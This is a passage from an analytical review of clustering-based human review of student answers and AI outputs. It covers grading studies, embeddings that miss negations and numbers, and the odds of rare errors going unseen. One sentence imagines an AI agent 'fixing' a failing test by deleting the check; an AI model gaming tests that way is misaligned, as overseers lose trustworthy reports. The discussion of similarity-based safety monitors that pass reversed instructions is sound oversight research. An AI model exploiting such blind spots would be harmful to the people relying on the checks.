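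Whether 85% is a good result also depends on the base rate. Zesch and colleagues point out that the study used 1,668 very short answers and reported accuracy without a measure such as kappa, so the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were distributed. For comparison, marking every Powergrading answer correct gives 84.6% accuracy.

In 2015, Zesch and colleagues tried label propagation on longer answers from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition in automatic scoring. These answers average 48 words and punctuation marks, compared with four in the Powergrading data, and are scored from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. They wanted to train a classifier with as few human labels as possible, so they measured success by how well the classifier scored answers. For comparison, they trained classifiers on 1,000 random selections of answers for each number of labels.

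When trained only on the representatives, the classifier did about as well as with an average random selection. On the Powergrading answers, copying each representative's label to the rest of its cluster improved the results significantly, especially when there were few labels. On the longer ASAP answers, copying labels made the classifier do worse than with the worst random selection, and labelling more representatives hardly helped. Copying gave the classifier many more examples, but too many of them had the wrong score.

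Part of the problem is that a small number of clusters can be pure only if the computer has almost solved the grading problem already. With four possible scores and four clusters, for example, each cluster would have to contain all the answers with one score. Zesch and colleagues expected more clusters to produce some small, pure ones and some large, mixed ones.

They therefore tried using only the pure clusters. This worked well on both datasets, with results close to those of the best random selections. But a person can only tell that a cluster is pure by looking through it, so the method again required scanning. They avoided that work in the simulation by calculating purity from the known scores.

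To account for the extra work of judging a cluster, Zesch and colleagues introduced an "exchange rate" between clusters and single answers. At 4:1, a teacher could score four answers in the time needed for one cluster. On the ASAP answers, using pure clusters was somewhat better than an average random selection at 2:1 but slightly worse at 4:1. They left the true rate to future studies with real teachers but thought it would be closer to 4:1 than to 1:1, which would leave no saving on the longer ASAP answers. On the Powergrading answers, clusters were worthwhile at every rate tested.

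The Microsoft Research slides give speeds of 2.8 seconds per answer in a cluster and 10 seconds per answer in a flat list, which allow a rough check. At those speeds, a cluster of about 15 answers takes as long as four separate answers, a ratio of 4:1. With around 1,700 answers to each ASAP question, 64 clusters would contain 27 answers on average, so the ratio would be about 7:1. It may well differ for longer answers, since a teacher can recognise a four-word answer at a glance but has to read a paragraph. Even so, these speeds give no reason to expect a ratio below 4:1 for clusters of about 27 answers.

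### Using some of the labels before clustering

Horbach and Pinkal tried to improve the clusters by reducing the effect of irrelevant features. In their semi-supervised version, a person labels some answers first, and the computer uses those labels to identify which features matter.

For each ASAP question they took 1,000 answers and allowed 150 human labels. The procedure had four steps:

1. A person scores 110 answers chosen at random, called seeds.
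2. The computer keeps the features that best predict the seeds' scores, usually 100 or 200 of them.
3. It forms 40 clusters. Each pair of seeds with different scores has a "cannot-link" constraint, which adds a penalty if both end up in the same cluster. After each round, the computer also adjusts the weights of the features to move such pairs further apart.
4. The person scores the answer nearest the centre of each cluster, and the computer copies that score to the other members.

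The 110 seeds form 5,995 pairs, so a modest number of labels can produce thousands of constraints. Seeds with the same score get no "must-link" constraint, because two answers can both deserve 0 points for different mistakes.

The table compares this method with ordinary clustering and with a classifier trained on the same number of labels. Kappa is quadratically weighted, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

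| Method | Kappa, ASAP answers (150 labels) | Kappa, Powergrading answers (50 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic clustering | 0.504 | 0.793 |
| With feature selection | 0.522 | 0.724 |
| With constraints as well | 0.523 | 0.749 |
| With adjusted feature weights as well | 0.566 | 0.770 |
| Same clusters, majority verdict known | 0.636 | 0.786 |
| Classifier, all features | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| Classifier, selected features | 0.622 | 0.721 |

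On the longer answers, the full method closed slightly more than half of the gap between basic clustering and the better classifier. Most of the gain came from adjusting the feature weights, and the constraints added almost nothing until the computer used them to make those adjustments. Results varied widely between questions, with kappas for the full method ranging from 0.38 to 0.74. The classifier with selected features did better than the full method on all ten questions. For both methods, Horbach and Pinkal used the number of features that worked best for each question, which a teacher wouldn't know in advance.

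On the very short answers, basic clustering beat every realistic alternative, including the semi-supervised version. Horbach and Pinkal attribute this to such short answers having few irrelevant features to remove. The semi-supervised version also used 40 of its 50 labels on seeds, which left enough for only 10 clusters. Basic clustering used all 50 on representatives and so had 50 clusters.

If every representative's correct verdict matched its cluster's majority verdict, kappa on the longer answers would be 0.636, higher than for either classifier. Representatives that don't match the majority therefore lower kappa by 0.07, which is more than the difference between semi-supervised clustering and the better classifier. The clusters contain enough information to be competitive with the classifier, but a teacher who reads one answer per cluster can't tell which representatives don't match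 the majority.

Horbach and Pinkal also varied how they split the person's labels between seeds and representatives. With totals of 100 to 250 labels, the best results on the longer answers always came from using 75–80% of the labels on seeds. Beyond a certain point, improving the distance measure helped more than making more clusters. The computer can also save labels by choosing seeds that are likely to become representatives later. This raised the number of representatives that already had a label from about 4 of the 40 to 11. Using the saved labels on more seeds raised kappa to 0.577.

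Lui, Ng and Cheung (2022) used human grades to guide the computer towards purer clusters and improved grading quality with the same number of human actions. Andersen, Zehner and Goldhammer (2022) built a clustering assistant for people who sort open-ended answers into categories, and found that it reduced manual work while keeping considerable accuracy.

### Embeddings and language-model graders

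The label propagation experiments by Horbach, Zesch and their colleagues relied mainly on surface features such as words and letter sequences. Embeddings might do better on longer answers because they can place differently worded texts close together. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, tested this on a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich.

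Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer used 992 handwritten solutions to four problems, from 252 students. The language model GPT-5.4 converted the handwriting into five kinds of text, from literal transcripts to descriptions of what the student had done. Nine embedding methods then turned each text into numbers for clustering. The clustering did not use the scores, and the researchers checked afterwards whether solutions in the same cluster had similar scores.

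The similarity of two solutions was weakly related to the closeness of their scores. The highest rank correlation was 0.198, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put the pairs in the same order. Descriptions generally worked better than literal transcripts, while the choice among the better embedding methods made little difference.

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer required at least 70% of the solutions to be in clusters of five or more, since smaller clusters would save little work. They then used the scores to pick the best number of clusters for each problem, which gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The best combination used an average of 47 clusters for about 248 solutions per problem. Within the clusters of five or more, the scores still had an average standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest scores in a cluster were about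 7 points apart.

If label propagation copied the score of one randomly chosen cluster member to another, the expected squared error would be about 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the cluster's scores, because both scores vary around the cluster's average. With σ = 2.5, the typical error would be √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5 points. Choosing a more central member might reduce the error, but the clusters would still contain solutions with very different scores.

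Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer describe the clusters as "score-enriched but not score-equivalent". They consider the clusters useful for browsing solutions, finding examples and organising human review, but not for giving marks without checking. In a small follow-up test with invented answers about a heat engine, one of the embedding methods placed correct statements near similarly worded wrong ones. Their study covers one exam with long worked solutions, which are hard to cluster, so it doesn't show how embeddings would perform on the one-line answers where older methods already did well.

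Language models have also made it less necessary to copy marks. A language model would have to judge 31,125 pairs to compare 250 solutions with one another, which is why embeddings are attractive for clustering. It can grade the same solutions by reading each one once. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer suggest that grading by a language model with a rubric may be more direct than clustering, since a language model already transcribes the handwriting.

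Some recent systems use clusters to choose examples. *SteLLA* (2025) describes a grader that clusters embeddings of students' answers and gives a language model the answer nearest the centre of each cluster as an example. The model then grades every student's answer. An untypical example could still distort the model's grading, but its mark isn't automatically applied to the whole cluster. Boonsarngsuk, Arpanantikul and colleagues (2025) are similarly concerned with which answers a human should grade. Their method scores new answers by comparing them with graded ones, and a random selection may not cover the full range of scores.

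Other systems choose what a person should read without using clusters. *CHiLLER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model grades each answer and estimates its confidence in the grade. The system accepts high-confidence grades and sends the other answers to the teacher. Its developers want to keep a teacher involved because a language model can agree well with human graders overall and still grade the same answer differently on different runs. An unusual answer's grade no longer depends on the other answers in a cluster, but the teacher still won't see the answer if the model grades it wrongly with high confidence.

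## Why similar items can deserve different verdicts

One judgement can apply to a whole cluster only if items with similar features deserve the same verdict. Whether they do depends on the grouping method, because every method keeps some differences between texts and discards others. The table lists the methods in order, from the strongest guarantee about a group's members to the weakest.

| Items grouped by | Differences kept | Differences discarded | What members are sure to share |
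|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplication | Every character, or every character except capitals | Anything outside the text | The same text |
| Behaviour of programs on tests | Results on the inputs tried | Results on other inputs, and how the program reaches them | The same results on those inputs |
| Shared words | Which words occur | Word order, and often common words such as "not" | Some vocabulary |
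| Embeddings | Mostly topic and wording | Often negations, numbers and other small changes | Nothing specific |
| Summaries by a language model | Whatever the summary mentions | Whatever it leaves out | A similar description, which may be wrong |

Copying one verdict to a whole cluster is safe when the clustering method preserves every difference that the verdict depends on. The methods near the bottom of the table are still attractive because they can group texts that share no wording, which leaves fewer groups to read.

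### Exact duplicates

Horbach and Pinkal count 2,434 distinct answers among the 6,980 in the Powergrading data. A teacher who reads each distinct answer once therefore avoids 65% of the readings without using any measure of similarity. The counts for each question in Basu and colleagues total 2,532, which would make the saving 64%.

Identical answers to the same quiz question deserve the same mark, but outside a quiz, identical texts can deserve different verdicts depending on what they reply to. "Yes, that's fine" is a harmless reply to a question about a comma and possibly a dangerous one to a question about mixing two medicines. Comparing whole conversations instead of single replies would avoid this problem, but conversations are rarely identical.

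The saving also depends on the texts being short. The longer school answers that Horbach and Pinkal used contain no duplicates, so any saving on such texts has to come from treating different texts as if they were the same.

### Answers that share words

Powergrading's similarity measure relied heavily on shared words and letters. To find its errors, Basu and colleagues compared each answer with the answer key using the measure, then looked at the cases where all three graders agreed on the opposite mark. They found 313 such answers, or 4.5% of the total.

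In 224 cases the measure rejected a right answer. Some people wrote that the Declaration of Independence let the colonies "become our own country" or made them "no longer one of their subjects", while the key listed independence and being free from Great Britain. Such errors do limited harm in clustering, because if two right answers end up in different clusters, the teacher reads one more representative and both answers can still get the right mark.

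The other 89 were wrong answers that the measure accepted, including "speaker", "speaker of the senate" and "senate speaker", where the key has "speaker of the house". One right answer to the question of who makes federal laws is "Senate and House", but the measure accepted many answers that named only one of the two. These answers share words with the key but lack a word needed to be correct.

The 89 wrongly accepted answers are only 1.3% of all answers, but most answers were right and so couldn't be wrongly accepted. The most lenient grader marked 1,017 answers wrong, so all three graders marked at most 1,017 of the same answers wrong. The measure therefore accepted at least 8.8% of the answers that all three marked wrong. Using the most lenient grader for each question lowers the maximum to 932 and raises the share to at least 9.5%. Overall, the measure agreed with the graders on 92.9%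 of marks.

These figures describe the measure's verdicts on single answers, not the purity of the clusters. When answers are clustered, "speaker of the senate" joins the nearest medoid, which might be another wrong answer if many students had made the same mistake. A mistake that only one or two students make is less likely to have its own medoid and more likely to join the right answers.

After reading the 89 errors, Basu and colleagues suggest two additional features. One would check whether modifiers match, so that "of the senate" and "of the house" count as a mismatch. The other would detect that the key joins two things with "and".

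### One negation, one digit, one operator

The same problem is easy to construct in other kinds of text. Each row of the next table has an invented item, a version with one small change that reverses the verdict, and a rewording that keeps the verdict the same. Overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. For the program, names and symbols count as words, but brackets and colons don't.

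| Item | Small change, opposite verdict | Overlap | Rewording, same verdict | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe to take these tablets together | It is not safe to take these tablets together | 8/9 = 0.89 | You can combine both medicines without risk | 0/15 = 0 |
| Take 5 mg twice a day | Take 50 mg twice a day | 5/7 = 0.71 | The dose is 5 mg every twelve hours | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| `if amount + fee <= balance: pay()` | `if amount + fee < balance: pay()` | 6/8 = 0.75 | `if balance >= amount + fee: pay()` | 6/8 = 0.75 |

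In the first two rows, any cut-off low enough to group the item with its rewording also groups it with its opposite. If the computer first drops common words and its list includes "not", as many such lists do, the first item and its opposite become identical. In the third row, the two overlaps are equal, although one change has no effect and the other makes the program refuse customers whose balance exactly covers the amount and the fee. The *TipsC* paper illustrates its tool with a similar pair of programs from a programming site, which differ mainly in that one lacks a check that a number is at most 2,000.

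The examples are invented, but the pattern is common in ordinary writing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, notes that reversing an instruction usually means inserting or swapping a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In Frias's test texts, reversals overlapped with the original by about 0.72 on average, and full restatements by about 0.06.

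### Do embeddings keep these differences?

Embeddings might be expected to handle the rewordings better than word overlap does. The harder test is whether they also keep the reversals apart.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was 77% of the time, but for pairs rated roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

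In longer texts, a negation can affect similarity even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" in medical reports may get a high similarity even from an embedding model chosen for its handling of medical terms.

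Frias audited a safety check in a working AI agent system. The check compared each rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if the similarity of their embeddings fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, all of which had similarities of at least 0.832. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug", for participants with chest tightness, to "Administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.9608. A different cut-off would hardly have helped, because faithful rewrites had similarities in the same range.

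In that audit, the similarity scores did worse on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity than on negations. For changed quantities, a faithful rewrite scored higher than an altered one in only 16% of comparisons on one set of texts and 7% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well embedding models distinguish numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, thirteen models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models scored 56%, and older types scored 51%. Accuracy on four-digit numbers was about the same as guessing, and extra training on financial texts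 gave no clear benefit.

This test is harder than clustering, because a model has to place 20% on the right side of 15%, while clustering only requires keeping 20% apart from 5%. Deng and colleagues also compared sentences about a shareholding that differed only by one unit in the number. The similarities between these sentences were close to 1, much higher than those between the bare numbers. Few verdicts would depend on a difference of one unit, but the comparison shows that the surrounding words can outweigh a number. A patient note with a blood pressure of 180/110 has almost the same wording as one with 120/80.

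Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tried a wider range of changes. A language model made two versions of each of 83,263 texts: a near-copy with one fact altered, such as beryllium for magnesium, and a rewrite in another style with all the facts intact. On 8,327 texts held back for testing, an ordinary embedding model placed the near-copy closer than the rewrite to the original 99.58% of the time. This is a severe test, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and the near-copy's advantage grew with the length of the rewrite. But on average the near-copy was also closer among the quarter of texts that were expanded least.

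Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two strongest embedding models gave the paraphrase a higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But in ordinary writing, reversals and paraphrases don't have the same overlap. When Frias set close-worded reversals against freely worded agreements, every reversal scored higher than every agreement in 13 of 18 tests. These figures are rough, because the test sets had only ten pairs of each type, labelled by one person. They suggest that wording affects similarity scores more than meaning does, and that the choice of embedding model matters.

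The clustering step makes matters worse for rare items. Suppose that, as in Powergrading, the algorithm chooses clusters to reduce the total distance between items and their medoids. Three hundred instructions say to withhold a drug and three say to administer it, at a distance of 1 − 0.9608, or about 0.04. A separate cluster for the three would reduce the total by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Suppose also that 40 faithful rewordings of another instruction lie 0.10 from their medoid. A second medoid that halved this distance would reduce the total by 40 × 0.05 = 2. With one cluster to spare, the algorithm would therefore split the 40 texts that agree and leave the three dangerous ones among the 300. If 150 instructions had said "administer", a separate cluster for them would have reduced the total by 150 × 0.04 = 6, so the algorithm would have given them one.

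### Summaries written by a language model

A reviewer can also have a language model describe each item and then cluster the descriptions. This removes differences in style and can bring out what the items have in common. Such descriptions generally worked better than transcripts on the ETH Zurich exam.

A description can also omit the detail that decides the verdict. "Fixed the failing test" could describe an AI agent that repaired a program or one that deleted the check the program had failed. Their summaries would be identical, so no clustering method could separate them from the summaries alone. The original records would still differ, but the reviewer would have to open both to find out.

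Some systems allow for this by judging the members of a group separately. *CFlow* (Zhang, Oney and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for looking through thousands of student programs. A language model labels the purpose of each line of code and checks the line for errors, and the tool then groups similar lines. It colours each group between red and green according to the share of its lines that are correct. A line can thus have the same purpose as others in its group and still be wrong. In a trial with 16 people and more than 6,000 programs, participants found mistakes in half the time they needed with an earlier type of tool. They used the groups to find patterns, and the verdict on one line was not applied to the others.

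### Programs that behave alike

Programs offer a possibility that ordinary text doesn't, because a computer can run them and compare what they do. Glassman, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *OverCode*, used this to group thousands of solutions from an online programming course. All the solutions had already passed the course's automatic tests. OverCode processes them in four steps:

1. It gives every program the same layout and removes comments and blank lines.
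2. It runs each program on the same test input and records the values that each variable takes.
3. If variables in different programs go through the same sequence of values, it gives them the same name, normally the one that most students chose.
4. It puts programs that now have the same set of lines in one group, whatever the order of the lines.

In an exercise on calculating powers, for example, one student names the loop counter i and another names it k. For 5 to the power 3, both variables take the values 0, 1 and 2, so OverCode gives them the same name. OverCode can then group the two programs together if their other lines also match.

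OverCode discards layout, comments, variable names and the order of lines. It keeps the rest of the text of each line, including operators, so it would separate the `<=` and `<` programs in the table above. A method that compared only results would separate them only if a test had a balance exactly equal to the amount plus the fee. With a balance of 100, an amount of 50 and a fee of 0.50, both programs pay out.

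The members of an OverCode group are so alike that Glassman and colleagues pick the program to display at random. The drawback is that the method produces many groups. The 3,842 solutions to the powers exercise formed 862 groups, 684 of them with a single member, so reading one program per group would reduce the number of readings by 78%. In an exercise on derivatives, the largest group had only 22 members, and 959 solutions were each in a group of their own.

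A teacher can reduce the number of groups by telling OverCode which differences to ignore. The two largest groups in the powers exercise, with 1,534 and 374 members, differed only in whether students wrote `result = base * result` or `result *= base`, and one rule merged them. The teacher decides this after seeing the difference, whereas a distance measure fixes the decision in advance for every pair.

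Solutions that all produce correct results can still deserve different verdicts. The powers exercise required students to use repeated multiplication in a loop, but 60 solutions used recursion, where a function calls itself, and others used Python's built-in power operator. All of these solutions passed the tests, but some of the teaching staff who tried OverCode considered them wrong. Grouping by test results alone would have put them with the solutions that followed the instructions.

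### When the items are examples instead of programs

OverCode's approach depends on having programs to run. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024), in a study of conceptual mutation testing, had something harder to group. Before writing a program, their students wrote examples of what it should do, each with an input and the expected output. The researchers wanted to group the wrong examples by the misunderstanding behind them. Since all of these examples are wrong, the verdict is the type of mistake.

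One misunderstanding is that the median of a list is the item in the middle, even if the list is not in order. It leads to both of these examples:

- `median([1, 3, 2]) is 3`
- `median([4, 678, 0, 99, 3]) is 0`

They share three of nine different words and numbers, an overlap of 0.33. The next two examples come from different ideas about lists with an even number of items:

- `median([1, 2]) is 1`
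- `median([1, 2]) is 2`

They differ in one character, and their overlap is 1, because both contain exactly the same words and numbers in a different arrangement.

Prasad and colleagues sorted 277 wrong examples from three assignments by hand, which took two experts a month. They compared the computer's clusters with this sorting using the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each cluster contains only one misunderstanding and each misunderstanding stays in one cluster. Clustering by the number of changed characters scored between 0.41 and 0.45. A tool that compares the structure of code scored lower, between 0.12 and 0.27.

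OverCode could not group the examples. It requires a model solution and a set of tests, and a wrong example has no model solution. An example also has hardly any variables of its own to trace, since the interesting steps happen inside the correct program it calls.

The researchers therefore had to make the examples behave differently. For each assignment, they listed the properties of a correct solution and wrote programs that each broke one of them. An assignment on comparing documents had seven such properties and 14 faulty programs, including one that treated "A" and "a" as different words. They ran every wrong example against every faulty program and recorded whether the two agreed. They then put examples with exactly the same pattern of agreement in one cluster.

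These clusters scored 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83 on the three assignments. However, the scores leave out the examples that agreed with none of the faulty programs, which made up 51%, 71% and 74% of the total. In the documents assignment, this excluded 800 of the 1,546 wrong examples. Like the answers in Powergrading's misfit cluster, the only thing these examples are certain to have in common is that they match nothing on the list. More than 80% of those the experts had labelled by hand were typing errors or had nothing to do with a misunderstanding, but a reviewer could not know this from the pattern.

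Even the clusters that did match a faulty program weren't always uniform. The researchers read half of the 68 examples in the second-largest cluster for the documents assignment and found typing errors alongside several different misunderstandings, all of which happened to match the same faulty program.

### Learning features for the verdict

One reply is that all these methods use the wrong features and that a computer can learn better ones from examples of the verdict in question. Horbach and Pinkal did a version of this when they used scored answers to adjust the distance, which improved results on longer answers. In radiology, *QureRadEmbed* (2026) notes that the training of general embedding models doesn't specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement matters to a doctor. Its own model learns from reports ranked by how closely they agree clinically.

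Cao's results suggest that fairly few examples may be enough when the relevant information is already in the embedding. The method uses sets of three sentences: a text, a paraphrase and a version with the opposite meaning. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding. For each position k in the embedding, Cao subtracts its term for the text and its opposite from its term for the text and its paraphrase. The average of these differences, v̄ₖ, is high for positions that bring paraphrases closer than opposites. After rescaling the averages, Cao gives each position the weight

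wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(a·v̄ⱼ),

where a larger a puts more emphasis on the useful positions.

On a test with negations and antonyms, eight embedding models picked the right paraphrase from three options. Weights learned from 200 examples raised their average accuracy from 59% to 74%, and 1,000 examples raised it only to 75%. Weights learned from sentences with a simple "not" raised accuracy on the same test by 2.4 points. The examples have to contain the kind of error the reviewer wants to catch, and examples of a related kind may help little.

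*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses more compute by retraining the embedding model itself on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. It finds that the diversity of the examples matters more than their number. Adeola also retrained a model, using 66,610 of the sets with an altered fact. The share of test cases in which the faithful rewrite was closer than the altered copy rose from 0.4% to 29.4%, so the model still got most of them wrong. It also became worse at other tasks, with precision falling from 98.8% to 88.4% when Adeola used it to find all the versions of a text in a large collection.

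Improvements may also fail to carry over to new texts. Frias trained a correction that used word overlap as well as embedding similarity, then tested it on two other sets of texts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 0.75 on the first set. On the second, which came from a separate writing session, it was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, so a team that tested only on the first set would have missed the failure. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two sets.

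Learning a feature for a serious error requires examples of that error, which are scarce if the error is rare. If one item in 10,000 contains it, a reviewer would have to read two million randomly chosen items on average to find 200 examples, and clustering is meant to avoid that much reading.

Inventing the errors takes much less work, and Adeola's altered facts show that a language model can produce thousands of them. But someone has to think of the type of error first. Prasad and colleagues could measure how well experts do this, because course staff had written and refined their own faulty programs over several years. On the documents assignment, one or two of the staff's programs matched 2.3% of the wrong examples that students wrote in 2021. The researchers replaced them with programs they chose by studying students' earlier mistakes, and the share rose to 23.9% in 2022. On the other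 two assignments, it rose from 5.7% to 10.6% and from 4.6% to 11.7%.

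## The chance that a rare error goes unseen

When the features don't separate serious errors from good outputs, both kinds end up in the same clusters. Whether the reviewer sees an error then depends on which outputs they read. Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 outputs, and 20 of them contain a serious error, such as an instruction to give a patient a drug that should be withheld. An algorithm sorts the outputs into 50 clusters of 200, and a reviewer reads one output from each. This example tests two premises of the method, that the representative is typical of its cluster and that the remaining errors are few and do little harm.

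Error rates can be much lower than the example's 0.2%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 outputs (0.008%) from one version of a language model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that rare but severe failures can matter in practice once a model is used at scale.

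### One random reading per cluster

If a cluster has n items and m of them are errors, a representative drawn at random is an error with probability m/n. For the whole collection, the chance of drawing at least one error depends on how the 20 errors are spread across the clusters.

If 20 errors are scattered, one in each of 20 clusters, the reviewer has a 1/200 chance of reading the error in any given cluster. The expected number of errors read is 20 × 1/200 = 0.1. The chance of missing all of them is (199/200)²⁰, or 90.5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is 9.5%.

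The reviewer has a 20/200, or 10%, chance of reading one of the 20 errors if they are all in the same cluster of 200, and is certain to read one if the errors have a cluster to themselves.

| Where the 20 errors are | What the reviewer reads | Expected errors read | Chance of reading at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 clusters | One output per cluster | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| All in one cluster of 200 | One output per cluster | 0.1 | 10% |
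| In a cluster of their own | One output per cluster | 1 | 100% |
| Anywhere | 50 outputs drawn from the whole collection | 0.1 | 9.5% |

As long as every cluster has 200 members, the arrangement of the errors hardly matters. The chance of reading at least one error can't exceed the expected number read, so it is at most 10%. A result from election auditing provides the lower limit. A proposed US law would have required an audit of at least one precinct in every county, and Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, calculated the chance that one random precinct per county would miss all the corrupted ones. With clusters in place of counties, their result is

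∏ᵢ (1 − mᵢ/nᵢ) ≤ (1 − 1/n_max)ᴹ,

where cluster i has nᵢ items and mᵢ errors, n_max is the size of the largest cluster, and M is the total number of errors. With a largest cluster of 200 and 20 errors, the chance of missing them all is at most 90.5%. The reviewer's chance of seeing an error is therefore always between 9.5% and 10%.

### Several random draws

The last row of the table requires a formula for k draws from a collection of n items with m errors. If the reviewer never reads the same item twice, the chance of seeing at least one error follows from the hypergeometric distribution:

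1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good items. It can also be calculated one draw at a time. In the example, the first output is good with probability 9,980/10,000, the second with probability 9,979/9,999 if the first was good, and so on. Multiplying 50 such factors gives 0.9045, so the chance of seeing an error is 9.55%.

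When the sample is a small part of the collection, removing an item hardly changes the odds for the next draw. We can then use the approximation

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p = m/n. For the example this is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.53%. The approximation is less accurate for larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 corrupted precincts among 400, Aslam and colleagues calculate that an auditor must check 103, while the approximation gives 119.

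These formulas assume that anyone who reads an error recognises it. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), uses the hypergeometric formula to plan searches for contamination in buildings. Its assumptions include random selection and correct classification of every sample. The second assumption is optimistic for a person reading AI outputs. If the reviewer recognises a serious error only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the scattered errors falls from 9.5% to 7.7%.

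### When clusters do better than a random sample

With K clusters of different sizes, the expected number of errors read is

m₁/n₁ + m₂/n₂ + … + m_K/n_K,

compared with K × M/N for K outputs drawn at random from all N. To see which is larger, consider a single error. If it is in a cluster of n items, one reading per cluster finds it with probability 1/n. A random sample finds it with probability K/N, which is 1 divided by the average cluster size. One reading per cluster is therefore more likely to find errors in clusters of below-average size and less likely to find those in larger ones.

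The difference can be large. Suppose that one cluster has 5,100 outputs and the other 49 have 100 each. If 20 errors are scattered among the small clusters, the reviewer will read 0.2 of them on average and has an 18% chance of seeing at least one, about twice the chance with a random sample of 50 outputs. If all 20 are in the large cluster, the chance is 20/5,100, or 0.4%, and a random sample is 24 times as likely to include one.

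The unfavourable case is realistic because some clusters in Powergrading grew far too large, and a few rare errors are likely to be grouped with the common outputs they resemble.

Software testers have debated the same question for decades. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and try at least one from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, note that one input per group is enough only if each group is homogeneous, meaning that either all of its inputs make the program fail or none do. They simulated groups with various failure rates and compared partition testing with random testing.

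Partition testing was usually only slightly better than random testing. In one set of simulations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In an earlier experiment that Hamlet and Taylor re-examined, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests chosen from 25 groups. Partition testing's advantage grew somewhat when the groups with high failure rates were also ones that random inputs rarely reached. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that a few groups with very high failure rates are more useful than many nearly homogeneous groups with ordinary ones. In cluster review, then, a clustering can be very pure overall and still help little in finding serious errors.

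Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) show in *Proportional Sampling Strategy* that if testers sample every group in proportion to its size, their chance of finding at least one failure is never lower than with random testing, wherever the failures are. No other way of dividing the tests among the groups has this guarantee. The proof assumes that testers may draw the same item twice, which makes almost no difference in a small sample.

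With one reading per cluster, the guarantee requires clusters of equal size. Chen and colleagues tested this arrangement on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. On average, it was about 7.5% more effective than random testing, with results for individual programs ranging from no significant improvement to 27%. In the 10,000-output example, equal clusters can raise the chance of detection from 9.5% to at most 10%, a relative gain of about 5%.

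Larger gains require errors to be concentrated in small clusters. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) distinguishes failure-causing inputs that form scattered points, narrow strips or compact blocks, and cites several studies in which such inputs formed connected regions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also found that language-model failures were concentrated, and used this to direct sampling towards them. But concentration alone isn't enough. In the second row of the table, all 20 errors are in one cluster, and the reviewer still misses them 90% of the time because the cluster also contains 180 good outputs.

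A reviewer who already suspects a particular error can make a small group for it, for example by collecting every output that mentions withholding or giving a drug. Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures, because such failures may be too infrequent to show up before it is too late. Their argument supports groups designed around a known danger, which an algorithm that groups outputs by general similarity would produce only by chance.

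### What a medoid reveals

All these probabilities assume that the representative is a random member of its cluster. But the distances between items determine which one is the medoid, so a reviewer who sees only the medoid sees an error only if the medoid is one.

Suppose that in the cluster with 180 good outputs and 20 errors, the good outputs are identical to one another, as are the errors, and the two groups are 0.04 apart. The distances from a good output to all other members add up to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, while those from an error add up to 180 × 0.04 = 7.2. The medoid is therefore a good output every time it is chosen, whereas a random representative would be an error 10% of the time.

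The medoid can also be an error. If 20 outputs give the same wrong instruction in standard wording and 180 correct ones each depart from that wording in a different way, the wrong instruction may be the most central, and the reviewer would then be certain to see it. We can't tell whether the medoid is correct or an error without knowing both the distances and the correct verdicts, and m/n is not the probability of either case.

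The representatives that are best for average accuracy can be the worst for finding rare errors. Choosing central items raised average accuracy in the simulation by Horbach and colleagues, but a reviewer who reads only central items will never read an unusual error.

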